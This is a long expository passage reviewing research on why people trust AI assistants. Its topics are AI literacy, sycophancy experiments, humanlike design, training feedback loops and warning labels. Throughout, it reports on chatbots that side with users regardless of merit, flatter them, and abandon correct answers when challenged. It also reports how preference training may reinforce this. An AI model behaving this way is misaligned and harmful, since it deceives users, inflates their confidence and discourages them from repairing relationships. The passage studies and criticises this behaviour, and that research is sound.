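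Results from the United States may not hold elsewhere. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that trust in ChatGPT and Gemini had risen over the previous year in nearly every market it tracks, and that distrust was concentrated in rich English-speaking countries. In Japan, both trust and use rose. In the United States, seven of the ten leading AI brands lost trust, but Gemini gained it. Americans evidently distinguish between AI brands, even though most polls ask about "AI companies" as a group.

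### Do people who know less want AI more?

Weizenbaum expected an explanation to destroy a program's magic. If he was right, people who understand AI should find it less attractive. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found this pattern in seven studies. They defined AI literacy as objective knowledge, usually measured with a multiple-choice test of 17 or 25 questions, and receptivity as a person's inclination to use AI.

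Longoni told The Capitol Forum that the result made no sense to the team at first, so they ran the study again and again. In every row of the table below, people with lower literacy scores were more receptive. The last column shows the share of the variation in receptivity that literacy statistically accounts for, calculated from the published test statistics.

| Participants | Measure of receptivity | Share accounted for |
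|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use generative AI for four writing assignments | 5% |
| 401 online workers | Use of five kinds of AI tool over six months | 8% |
| 1,006 adults, representative of the US | Preference for AI or a human in five tasks | 10% |
| 1,000 online participants | General readiness for AI products | 0.5% |
| 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI or a human in 26 tasks | 4% |

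These effects are modest. In the representative sample, each extra correct answer out of 25 went with a drop of 0.10 on a seven-point scale of preference for AI. Someone who scored one standard deviation (4.6 answers) below the average on the test would therefore be about half a point higher on that scale than an average scorer. Test scores accounted for at most 10% of the variation in preference.

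Tully and colleagues suggest that people who can't see how a program could write a funny story without a sense of humour find the feat magical and awe-inspiring, and so want to use it. In the representative sample, people with lower AI literacy scores agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". However, this sense of magic accounted for only about a tenth to a third of the link between lower literacy and greater interest in using AI in that study.

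The final study gives the theory better support. The researchers randomly assigned 1,006 people to consider tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial, or tasks that don't, such as checking a news outlet's sources. People who knew less about AI were keener on using it for the first kind of task, while people who knew more were keener on using it for the second. Knowledge doesn't seem to put people off AI in general. If the theory is right, knowledge would most discourage people from using AI companions, which seem to need human qualities more than almost any other product does.

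People with lower scores expressed less trust in AI. They thought it less capable and less ethical, and feared it more, yet they were more willing to use it. Someone relying only on people's views of AI's competence or ethics would have wrongly predicted that better-informed people would use it more.

In their first study, Tully and colleagues compared 27 countries using a 2021 Ipsos survey and an index of each country's AI talent. People in countries with more talent were less likely to agree that they trust companies using AI as much as other companies. But the index counts things like AI jobs and programming activity, which are poor measures of what an ordinary user knows. Richer countries also tend to have more AI engineers, and adjusting for development shrank the overall link between AI talent and receptivity by about two-fifths.

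### A challenge over chatbots

The study of past use is especially relevant because participants reported what they had done instead of what they would like to do. Inouzhe Valdes (2026) reanalysed its data in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*. Tully and colleagues had averaged people's use of image generators, productivity tools, website designers, health apps and writing assistants such as ChatGPT. Inouzhe Valdes reproduced the overall link and then separated the writing assistants from the rest.

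The link was strong for the other four tools, where each rise of one standard deviation in literacy cut the odds that someone had tried the tool by about a third. For writing assistants, the result depended on which controls the analysis used. After adjusting for age, income and other traits, the link was weak and not statistically significant (p = .387), and the predicted chance of never having used a writing assistant rose only from 27% among people with very low literacy scores to 35% among people with very high ones. The link was significant with the controls that Tully and colleagues had used (p = .010).

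Inouzhe Valdes chose this comparison after the data were public, and it doesn't affect the other six studies. The undergraduates, for example, were asked about a text generator. But they were asked only what they might do, and 42% of them failed an attention check, although excluding those who failed didn't change the result. The evidence that less knowledgeable people actually use chatbots more is therefore much weaker than the paper's title suggests.

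### Why this can't predict what teaching would do

Tully and colleagues measured people's knowledge without trying to change it. They nevertheless warn that demystifying AI may reduce its appeal, and the American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) raises the question for marketers of where creating excitement ends and misleading people begins. A company would fail Baier's test if it kept its product mysterious because an explanation would drive customers away. But the surveys can't establish that an explanation would do so.

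In the study of past use, people who scored well on the AI test also scored much better on history, biology, geography and literature. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for this, but they couldn't adjust for everything. Someone who knows a lot about AI may also write easily, or have colleagues who can check a draft, and so need a chatbot less. A lesson on word prediction wouldn't give Dorota either of those advantages, or anyone else to talk to at one in the morning. Disliking AI could also lead people to learn more about it, if they read more about its faults.

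Another comparison seems to point the opposite way. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29% of people who had heard a lot about AI expected it to benefit them personally, against 17% of those who had heard a little. Both groups were equally likely to expect harm (31%). But people who have heard a lot about AI don't necessarily know a lot about it. People with high incomes were also more likely both to have heard a lot and to expect benefits, so income may explain much of the difference. To isolate the effect of knowledge, researchers have to teach some people, chosen at random, and not others.

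Describing the four facts to users and asking whether they would quit would yield weak evidence, partly because people are poor judges of how knowledge affects use. Tully and colleagues asked four groups whether people who know more about AI want to use it more, and between 64% and 74% said yes. All 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at the customers who knew the most about AI.

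A respondent can also say "I would quit" without losing her saved conversations, finding another way to do her work or spending an evening without her AI companion. She may say it partly to seem like someone who takes privacy seriously. Her answer is a good guide to how much she disapproves, so it should be grouped with stated trust. The researcher would have to check her account a few months later to learn whether she left.

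## Experiments on what makes users trust an assistant

Researchers can test why people trust an assistant by randomly assigning them to versions that differ in one feature and comparing their trust ratings. Users who learn that they trust an assistant because it takes their side or sounds like a friend might reject that reason, while those who trust it for its accuracy would have no cause to. Experimenters have tested agreement, warmth and humanlike design, mostly without telling participants beforehand which feature was changed.

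### When the assistant takes the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 widely used models endorse users' actions. They gave the models 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts in which the forum had blamed the poster. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They sided with the poster in 51% of the forum cases and endorsed 47% of the potentially harmful actions.

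For the advice requests and the harmful actions, these rates exclude replies that didn't clearly take a side. That left a median of only 885 replies per model for the advice requests. Models often don't pass judgement, so the figures describe only which way they lean when they do.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants to test how such endorsement affects people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers used hidden instructions to make the model treat some participants' conduct as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and others' as the opposite. (The quotation comes from an earlier version of the paper with the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025.) In another experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a single reply.

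| Effect of a model that took the user's side, compared with one that blamed the user | Imagined quarrel | Real quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Trust in the model's performance | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Moral trust in the model | 6% higher | 9% higher |
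| Likelihood of using it again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

People were harder to sway about their own quarrels than about imaginary ones, but their trust rose at least as much. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received responses blaming them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received responses siding with them. The experiment was designed to detect effects like Dorota's decision not to ring her brother, although it measured letters and stated intentions rather than actual phone calls.

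Cheng and colleagues measured two kinds of trust. Performance trust is the belief that the model is dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous. Moral trust is the belief that it is truthful and considerate and has integrity and goodwill. These correspond roughly to the competence and alignment columns in Manzini and colleagues' table. People unsurprisingly found a supportive model more considerate. They also found it more capable, apparently taking its agreement as a sign of skill, even though every participant in the live chat was talking to the same underlying model.

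However, the experiment compared approval with condemnation and had no neutral group. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. Part of the gap in trust may therefore have come from people trusting a model less because it scolded them. Their distrust may even have been reasonable, since the critical model was instructed to call their conduct unjustified whatever they had done, which made its judgments no fairer than the flattering model's.

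### Compared with an ordinary assistant

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, included the ordinary assistant missing from that comparison. They made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions about its manner, and two were instructed to flatter, one mildly and one strongly. The fourth, called objective, was instructed to be respectful, judge claims on their merits, and hold its position unless the user gave it a reason to change. The researchers randomly assigned 200 people to one of the versions, and each person discussed three policy questions with it, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard.

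Participants rated their trust in the objective version at 3.73 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary assistant. They also found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying. Neither flattering version scored significantly higher than the ordinary assistant on any of these measures.

One explanation is that the ordinary assistant was already very agreeable. In a separate test without human participants, the researchers had the model answer factual questions and then repeatedly challenged its answers. The objective version ended with 82% of its answers correct, the ordinary version with 60% and the strongly flattering version with 9%. Without the challenges, all four versions did about equally well. The researchers also described each of 1,591 disputes from both sides. The strongly flattering version cleared both parties of blame in 63% of the disputes, the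 ordinary version in 25% and the objective version in 19%. Dorota could try this herself by describing the quarrel over the flat as her brother would.

These results don't establish that people prefer a less accurate assistant, because the trust ratings came from discussions of opinion, in which participants had little chance to see which version was more accurate. The objective instructions may also have changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, and Naveed and Fain can't tell which change people disliked. A rating of 3.73 is still well above the midpoint of the scale. In a second study, 198 people used the four versions for feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of their final drafts did not differ significantly between versions.

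People trusted the versions of the assistant to different degrees, but the versions changed people's minds about equally often, in roughly 37% of discussions. The objective assistant made people less sure of themselves in 14% of its discussions, compared with 4% for the ordinary assistant. A user might find that unpleasant and still be better off for it.

### Shared opinions and humanlike manners

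Agreement also raises trust when the subject is politics or science. In *Bytes of a Feather*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) had 1,000 people in the UK spend three to five minutes discussing a proposition with a model, on a topic such as taxes on the rich or the value of space exploration. They randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the proposition and to sound extroverted or introverted. Participants trusted the model more when it shared their opinion, and thought it more competent, warmer and more persuasive. Matching their personality had no such benefit. Introverts trusted the introverted model less than extroverts did.

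If someone has thought carefully about taxes and reached the right answer, she has a reason to trust a person who agrees with her, because the agreement is some evidence that they think well too. But the model's side was chosen at random, so its agreement was no evidence of good judgement. Participants who learned this would lose that reason for trusting it, although they could still admire how well it argued.

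People's opinions moved more towards the model's when they had disagreed with it at the start, even though they rated such models as less persuasive. This is partly because they had more room to move, since someone who already strongly supports space exploration can't become much more supportive. Measuring shifts in opinion also misses the influence an agreeable assistant can have by keeping people from reconsidering. Cheng and colleagues found that the model people trusted more also left them surer that they were in the right.

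A humanlike manner had a less predictable effect on trust. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies with 3,500 people in ten countries. In the first, about three-quarters of participants said they would prefer a more humanlike chatbot than the one they had just used. When asked what made the chatbot seem human or not, they mostly mentioned practical things, such as how the conversation flowed, whether it understood their point of view and how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness.

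The second study used these answers to design an experiment with 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Each participant talked to one of four versions of the assistant. The first had a plain, factual manner and a robot icon. The second had a human name and icon, used informal language and varied its reply speed. The third showed empathy and asked friendly follow-up questions, and the fourth combined the features of the second and third. Participants knew they were talking to software, and the researchers told the model not to claim to be human.

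Participants found the fully humanlike version more human, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, and wrote more to it, but they didn't trust it more. The researchers measured trust with a game in which a player hands over part of a stake in the hope of getting more back. Participants gave almost exactly as much to the most humanlike version as to the least, and the study was large enough to rule out all but small differences. They also rated the two versions about equally competent. The length of conversations would therefore have been a poor measure of trust in this experiment.

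The average hides differences between countries. Brazilians said they trusted the humanlike chatbot more, were more willing to use it again and saw it more as a friend. Japanese participants reacted the opposite way to the version that had a human name and casual style but no added empathy. These comparisons were exploratory and had only about 100 people in each group, so they are better evidence against generalising from Americans than for specific claims about Brazil or Japan. The conversations were also about everyday topics such as food, and people may respond differently to a humanlike manner when they are lonely or frightened.

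An assistant's warmth can affect what people do even if they don't decide to trust it more. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult factual questions and a chatbot that answered half of them wrongly. Some participants saw answers rewritten in a warm style, with emojis and friendly phrases. Everyone could check the answers online. People who saw the warm version were more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues had found that training a model to be warm can make it wrong more often, so a friendly product may both make more mistakes and make users more likely to accept them.

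### What happens when users notice

Some people discover on their own that an assistant is flattering them. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, written in the second half of 2025. Users described several ways of detecting the flattery. One proposed business ideas that he knew were bad, and ChatGPT supported them all. Others put the same question to Claude or Gemini, pretended to be somebody else, or noticed that ChatGPT reversed its answer whenever they objected.

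Many of these users said they no longer believed ChatGPT's praise. Some told it to challenge them, and one learned to skip the compliments at the start of each reply. Others switched to a rival assistant or stopped using AI for personal matters. One person had been sure that a project would succeed because of ChatGPT's encouragement, but gave the project up after concluding that the encouragement was flattery.

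Other users valued and defended the validation. Some were coping with trauma or isolation, and some compared the validation to a therapist's unconditional acceptance. By the researchers' rough keyword count, about 10% of the discussion expressed positive feelings about such behaviour and about 9% expressed serious concern. These figures don't measure how common either reaction is among users in general, because people who never noticed the flattery had no reason to write about it, and people who left ChatGPT may not have posted.

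Some experiments also suggest that flattery works less well when it is obvious. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) tested 224 people and found that compliments raised trust by making the model seem more like a social presence. But Noshin and colleagues, summarising earlier experiments, report that agreement lowered trust when the assistant was also very friendly, because people found the combination inauthentic or manipulative. Cheng and colleagues found a weaker effect using imagined quarrels. Taking the user's side still raised moral trust, but by less if the reply was also warm and chatty. People seem to have grown suspicious on their own in these cases, and suspicion of a friendly tone is much vaguer than knowledge of what the developer rewarded.

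A user who notices flattery may still be influenced by it. In the remaining experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 801 people read identical replies, but some were told that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who believed it came from an AI trusted it less, by about half a point for performance and a full point for moral trust. Yet the researchers found no significant difference in how far flattery changed the two groups' views of the quarrel. Fortune (2026) quoted one of the researchers, Dan Jurafsky, as saying that the replies affect even users who recognise that a model is sycophantic. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because knowing that a reply comes from an AI is different from knowing that the AI would have taken anyone's side.

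### How trusted flattery can become training data

Cheng and colleagues worry that users' approval may make assistants more flattering over time. An assistant sides with Dorota, and she gives the reply a thumbs-up or comes back the next night. The company trains the next version on such ratings, or releases whichever version brings the most people back. That version sides with users slightly more readily, and they reward it again. OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update fits this pattern. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a mathematical analysis, also finds that training can enlarge a mild preference, though it assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

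The loop depends on people choosing flattery, and they do so less consistently than the experiments might suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between AI answers. Ties were the most common result in all three. Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in two collections and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was harmless, because people often favoured agreement when the user was right.

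The exceptions matter for personal advice. In data from Chatbot Arena, a site where members of the public vote on answers, the researchers looked at cases in which the user had made an invalid claim about morality or a relationship. The winning answer was more agreeable than the losing one 23 percentage points more often than it was less agreeable. In a dataset from annotators in five countries, the winning answer was slightly more often the less agreeable one. Whether the data favor flattery can therefore depend on who chooses between the answers and what the developer asks them to judge.

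Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) pose a more serious challenge in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They tested three open models whose developers had published copies from each stage of training. Most of the sycophancy was already there after the imitation stage, before preference training began. Across three tests per model, preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and left it unchanged or lowered it in the other five.

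This weakens the claim that users' preferences are the main cause of flattery, and puts more responsibility on the developers who choose the examples. Yang and colleagues did not study thumbs-up ratings or return visits, so the feedback loop may still exist in commercial products. Some of OpenAI's example answers also come from existing models, so a newer model could learn flattery by imitating an older one that had learned it from users' ratings.

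The loop may also slow down by itself. Naveed and Fain found that people did not reward more flattery than the ordinary assistant already offered, at least in a short discussion of public policy. The April 2025 version of GPT-4o is a reason for caution, since it brought users back more often. Memory can add to the problem without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a profile of the user just before her question, 14 models became an average of seven percentage points more likely to agree inappropriately.

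### Does the trust depend on not knowing?

In *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, Gulati and Oliver (2026) argue that "ignorance can sustain trust". They think people trust chatbots largely because of fluent language and social cues, and might trust them less if they knew more about how uncertain the answers are or how the company uses data. They did not run an experiment, and the results on flattery don't prove their claim. Even if flattery raises trust and people fail to notice it, their trust may not depend on their not noticing.

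Some evidence supports that reading. Participants in the live chat described the flattering model as "objective", "fair" and "honest", and they mentioned objectivity about as often for that model as for the critical one. Their belief was false, because the flattering model had been instructed to take their side. Someone who trusted it for its objectivity would have lost that reason for trust on learning about the instructions, so her trust would fail the test that Williams and Geuss discussed. In the experiment that varied the supposed source of the reply, flattery also swayed people more if they thought their adviser more objective.

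But people can lose a reason for trusting an assistant and still trust it. Cheng and colleagues told participants about the instructions only after they had given their ratings, so there was no informed group to compare them with. The researchers suggest, as a question for later work, that preferences may shift once people can see the flattery, as when someone learns that a friend's praise was insincere. At least some people can recognise agreeable behaviour and still want it, as the Reddit users who defended ChatGPT's validation did.

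The size of the effect also doesn't establish how much trust users would lose if they knew about the flattery. Flattery raised moral trust in the live chat by about 0.45 points, or 9%, which implies that the model that blamed people still scored about 5 on a scale from 0 to 7. Most of the trust was evidently there without flattery. But people who discover that an assistant has flattered them may trust it less than if it had been blunt from the start, because they have been deceived. They might also forgive it or blame the company.

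Flattery from a computer can work even on people who know it is empty. *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) tested whether flattery from computers works like flattery from humans, and had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave them one of three types of feedback. In *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop*, Clifford Nass describes telling participants that a flattering computer had no means of evaluating their work. They still liked it as much as a computer whose feedback was accurate, and thought it just as smart. Its praise also improved their opinion of their own performance. This was a laboratory task, though, and believing the praise did them no harm.

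## Experiments with AI labels and sycophancy warnings

The flattery experiments by Cheng and colleagues had no informed group, so they could not show what a warning does. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings given before or during the conversation in a study of 2,610 people. They registered their predictions and analysis in advance, so they could not choose an analysis to suit the results.

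### Three banners above the same chatbot

The researchers showed people on an online research platform short descriptions of ambiguous disputes, for example over excluding someone or getting involved in somebody else's business. Those who had had a very similar experience then discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. All participants used the same version of GPT-4o. Its hidden instructions were to take the user's side, as in the live chat by Cheng and colleagues, and not to suggest a step such as apologising unless the user asked about it.

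The groups differed only in the banner above the chat, which stayed there for the whole conversation. One group saw no banner. The second group saw "This chatbot is AI, not human." The third group saw a label identifying the chatbot as AI, followed by the warning "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The fourth group saw the same warning with an extra sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being.

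Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they had been in the right. They also rated whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves. The researchers combined these three ratings into a measure of willingness to make amends.

| Change compared with no banner (d) | Plain AI label | Sycophancy warning | Warning with harms |
|---|---|---|---|
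| Moral trust | Less than 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Performance trust | Less than 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | Less than 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | Less than 0.08 either way | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to make amends | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The plain label, which resembles the notice that several new laws require, had no statistically significant effect on any measure. Both sycophancy warnings significantly lowered all four chatbot ratings in the table, but neither significantly changed how participants judged themselves or what they intended to do about the quarrel.

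The figures are values of Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two groups as a fraction of the typical spread in people's answers:

d = (average with the banner − average without it) / standard deviation

All of these effects are small. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of −0.18 puts the average warned person's moral trust at the 43rd percentile of people who saw no banner. A randomly chosen warned person would have lower trust than a randomly chosen unwarned person about 55% of the time, versus 50% if the warning had no effect. By comparison, *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports that people found medical advice more empathic (d = 0.27) and more reliable (d = 0.28) when its label named a human author instead of an AI.

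The effect on some participants may have been larger than the average. If only half the participants took in the warning, and it did nothing to the rest, it lowered moral trust by about 0.36 among those who did. That is still a modest effect for a warning that an AI adviser may agree with users even when the users are wrong.

### How firm the gap is

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings can change what people think of an assistant without reducing its influence. This matches the earlier hypothetical in which Dorota trusted her assistant less but still followed its advice. The trial supports their conclusion, though less firmly than the paper's title suggests.

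Before the trial, the researchers set 0.15 as the smallest improvement that would matter. They would conclude that a banner had no meaningful effect only if the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, excluded improvements that large. The sycophancy warning did not meet this standard for either outcome, because the intervals included reductions of up to 0.19 in people's feeling of being in the right and increases of up to 0.17 in their willingness to make amends. The longer warning met the standard for willingness to make amends, where the interval included increases of only up to 0.09, but not for feeling in the right.

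Some of the estimates on either side of the supposed gap are also close together. The longer warning lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11, which was statistically significant, and participants' sense of being in the right by 0.09, which was not. That 0.02 difference is no evidence that the warning affected one but not the other. The gap is clearer between moral trust, which fell by 0.16, and willingness to make amends, which barely changed.

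Another limit is that every participant talked to the flattering chatbot. If flattery raised people's feeling of being in the right by 0.2 standard deviations compared with an ordinary assistant, a warning that removed half of this influence would lower the feeling by 0.1. A trial with about 650 people in each group would miss that effect more than half the time. The earlier experiments by Cheng and colleagues don't show how large the influence really is, because they compared flattery with blame. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), which Ibrahim also led, used a neutral AI that offered several perspectives without taking sides. If researchers showed the banners above both a flattering and a neutral chatbot, they could measure what share of the influence each banner removed.

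### Why people might believe a warning and still be swayed

Ibrahim and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that a warning affects people's deliberate assessment of the chatbot, while flattery works by making them feel understood and cared for. Participants in the trial rated those feelings, and neither warning changed these ratings significantly (d was at most 0.07), as this explanation predicts. However, the researchers didn't vary how understood people felt, so they can't show that this feeling made people surer of themselves.

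The second explanation is that people don't apply a general warning to themselves. Someone may accept that chatbots flatter users but still assume that her own chatbot is right about her quarrel. Psychologists call this the third-person effect. None of the reported measures tests this explanation, but an experiment on politics gives it some support.

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to talk 2,144 Americans out of an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Among participants who saw no message beforehand, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among those who first read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the party they opposed and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with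 one of that party's politicians. A general notice that AI systems can be biased, and that their makers try to correct this, had significantly less effect than the partisan message.

People evidently can resist a chatbot after a short message, at least when the message concerns them personally. But this message gave them a reason to keep believing what they already believed, and in the transcripts they wrote more and argued harder. To heed a sycophancy warning, people have to doubt a verdict in their own favour, which is much less welcome. The two experiments could therefore have the same explanation, that people use a warning only when it helps their side.

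The political message also made people less open to persuasion that was probably beneficial. ChatGPT had instructions to stay truthful while arguing for the economists' view, and 34% of people who saw no message completely reversed their position, compared with 22% of those who saw the strongest version. The message weakened persuasion by about a quarter of a standard deviation but lowered general trust in AI chatbots by only a tenth of a standard deviation. Measuring trust alone would therefore have underestimated the message's effect on beliefs, whereas in the trial of sycophancy warnings it would probably have overestimated the warnings' effect.

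The third explanation is that a warning makes people feel they understand the system, so they rely on it more. Dorota might read the banner, decide that she now knows about flattery, and assume she has already corrected for it when she reads the next reply. The trial can't test this either. Participants who saw the warnings felt slightly less in the right on average, so false confidence did not outweigh whatever benefit the warnings had, but it could have offset part of it.

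The problem may extend beyond personal quarrels. Ibrahim and colleagues cite Marvel and Ju (2026), who found in *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI produces in political discussions. Careful users may be affected too. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built a mathematical model of users who revise their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. According to the trade publication PPC Land, warning these simulated users did not fully protect them from a sycophantic chatbot. No real person reasons like that, so the model doesn't predict how often people are misled, but it weakens the case that inattention explains the whole problem.

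### What one line leaves out

The warning said that the chatbot "may" agree with users who are wrong. It did not say how often, and the right response depends on that. Suppose Dorota thinks at first that she is as likely to be right about her brother as wrong. She assumes that her assistant always supports users who are right and also supports a share q of users who are wrong. After it supports her, the probability that she is right should be

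P(right, given support) = 1 / (1 + q)

If the assistant supports one wrong user in ten, she should now be 91% sure that she is right. If it supports half of them, she should be 67% sure. If it supports all of them, its support is not evidence either way, and she should stay at 50%. The banner is true in all three cases. In the trial, the assistant had instructions to support users whatever they had done, so it supported nearly every wrong user, but a participant who took "may" to mean "occasionally" could reasonably keep most of her confidence.

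The banner also gave no reason for the chatbot's agreement. A fully informed user would know how training and the company's incentives can encourage it, and might see her assistant's support as a product of the same process that made the assistant pleasant to use. The trial doesn't show whether she would resist the agreement better, because it tested one conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot and measured whether people said they would return, not whether they did.

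The trial does count against the narrower idea that companies could leave a flattering assistant unchanged and protect users with a line of text. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend changing the assistant, for example by having it present several perspectives or ask questions that help users think through a dispute.

### Learning that a kind message came from an AI

The plain label's failure may seem surprising, because *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) reports that people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. Participants described a difficult situation in their lives and received a reply from either a person or an AI. The researchers separately varied who participants thought had written it. Replies from the AI made people feel more heard than replies from untrained humans, partly because the AI offered emotional support without giving many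 practical suggestions.

The two effects roughly cancelled out, according to the researchers' university, USC (2024). With accurate labels, then, people felt about equally heard by the AI and by the humans. The penalty for the AI label was smaller among people who felt positively about AI, so it may shrink as the technology becomes familiar.

Later experiments produced the same penalty. Hebrew University's *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025) describes nine studies with more than 6,000 people, who rated identical messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had sent them. In *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins showed 547 people an email or social media post. Readers trusted it less if they learned that the writer had used AI, even though they thought it important for people to disclose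 AI use.

These results matter less for people who use assistants and companion apps, because they already know they are talking to software. In the experiments, the AI label contradicted a belief that a human had written the message. A person who thinks a stranger took the trouble to answer her has reason to feel less heard when she learns otherwise, and a reader may think JT should have written his own email. Dorota never thought someone was sitting up at one in the morning to hear about her brother, so a "not human" banner gives her no new reason to feel less heard.

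In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose between a deck of cards marked "human" and one marked "AI", and the labels were always true. They chose human replies more often. But when they chose AI, they rated its replies as better and felt more heard, even though they knew the replies came from an AI. Since participants could pick the AI deck whenever they liked, those who picked it often may have been people who were already comfortable with AI.

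Knowing that the listener is a machine can even be comforting. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies with 3,341 American adults. Participants worried less about being judged when support came from an AI, and this improved how they felt. They also expected little empathy from the AI and were pleasantly surprised. The studies concerned minor slights, such as a rude remark, and measured feelings immediately afterwards.

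Some experiments have found that the wording of a label matters too. In *See, trust, and interact* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026), 60 pupils at a Chinese high school saw social media replies written by bots. A simple label identifying the account as an AI bot raised trust in the replies, while one that also mentioned a large language model and automated responses slightly lowered it. This is weak evidence, with only about 20 pupils in each group, but it is another reason not to assume that the word "AI" always makes people more cautious.

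### The dispute over repeated reminders

Some laws require companion apps to repeat the notice that they are AI. New York's law also requires them to tell users that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". Policymakers expect regular reminders to make people less likely to depend on a chatbot (Higley, 2026, *How to signal chatbots aren't human*).

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, disputed this in an opinion paper in February 2026. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* sets out their argument. Several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots become strongly attached even though they know their companions aren't human. Many confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't mock them or spread what they say. Confiding tends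 to strengthen attachment, so a reminder that encourages people to confide could increase the dependence it was supposed to prevent.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also think a reminder could make a lonely person feel lonelier. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companionship, felt that she had nobody else and said while sharing personal difficulties, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI". Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that in the most extreme cases, reminders could contribute to suicidal thoughts. They base this on individual deaths and on what is known about isolation, not on an experiment with reminders.

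Their two objections are in tension. If reminders can't weaken attachment because users already know their companion is software, it is unclear why repeating this should make them confide more. The best answer is that a person can know something without having it in mind, and that being made to think about it may hurt even when it teaches her nothing. But supporters of reminders can use the same distinction. A user who knows that her companion is software may stop thinking about it during a long, emotional conversation, and a notice could remind her before she acts on the companion's advice.

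Supporters also object to making chatbots humanlike. Rick Claypool of the advocacy group Public Citizen described the "designed-in dangers" of humanlike systems in *Chatbots Are Not People* (2023). *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) gives this concern some support. The researchers randomly assigned people to chat with a companion or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. On average, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. But people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike were more likely to report that it had affected their relationships with family and friends.

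Reminders might reduce such effects if they made companions seem less human, but the evidence does not establish this, for two reasons. The researchers did not test reminders, and people who wanted company more were also more inclined to see the chatbot as humanlike. Effects on relationships may also be good. Daily chatting increased participants' desire to connect with other people during the first two weeks, and a supporter of reminders could hope that the sadness of confiding in a machine would sometimes do the same.

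The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues doesn't strongly support either side. Its plain label stayed in view throughout the conversation and had no detectable benefit, which suggests that an occasional notice would do little. The label also didn't make people feel less understood. But participants were using an unfamiliar chatbot to discuss a quarrel, and few of them probably depended on it for company. To settle the dispute, researchers would have to vary the reminders shown to established users of companion chatbots and track their attachment and distress for months.

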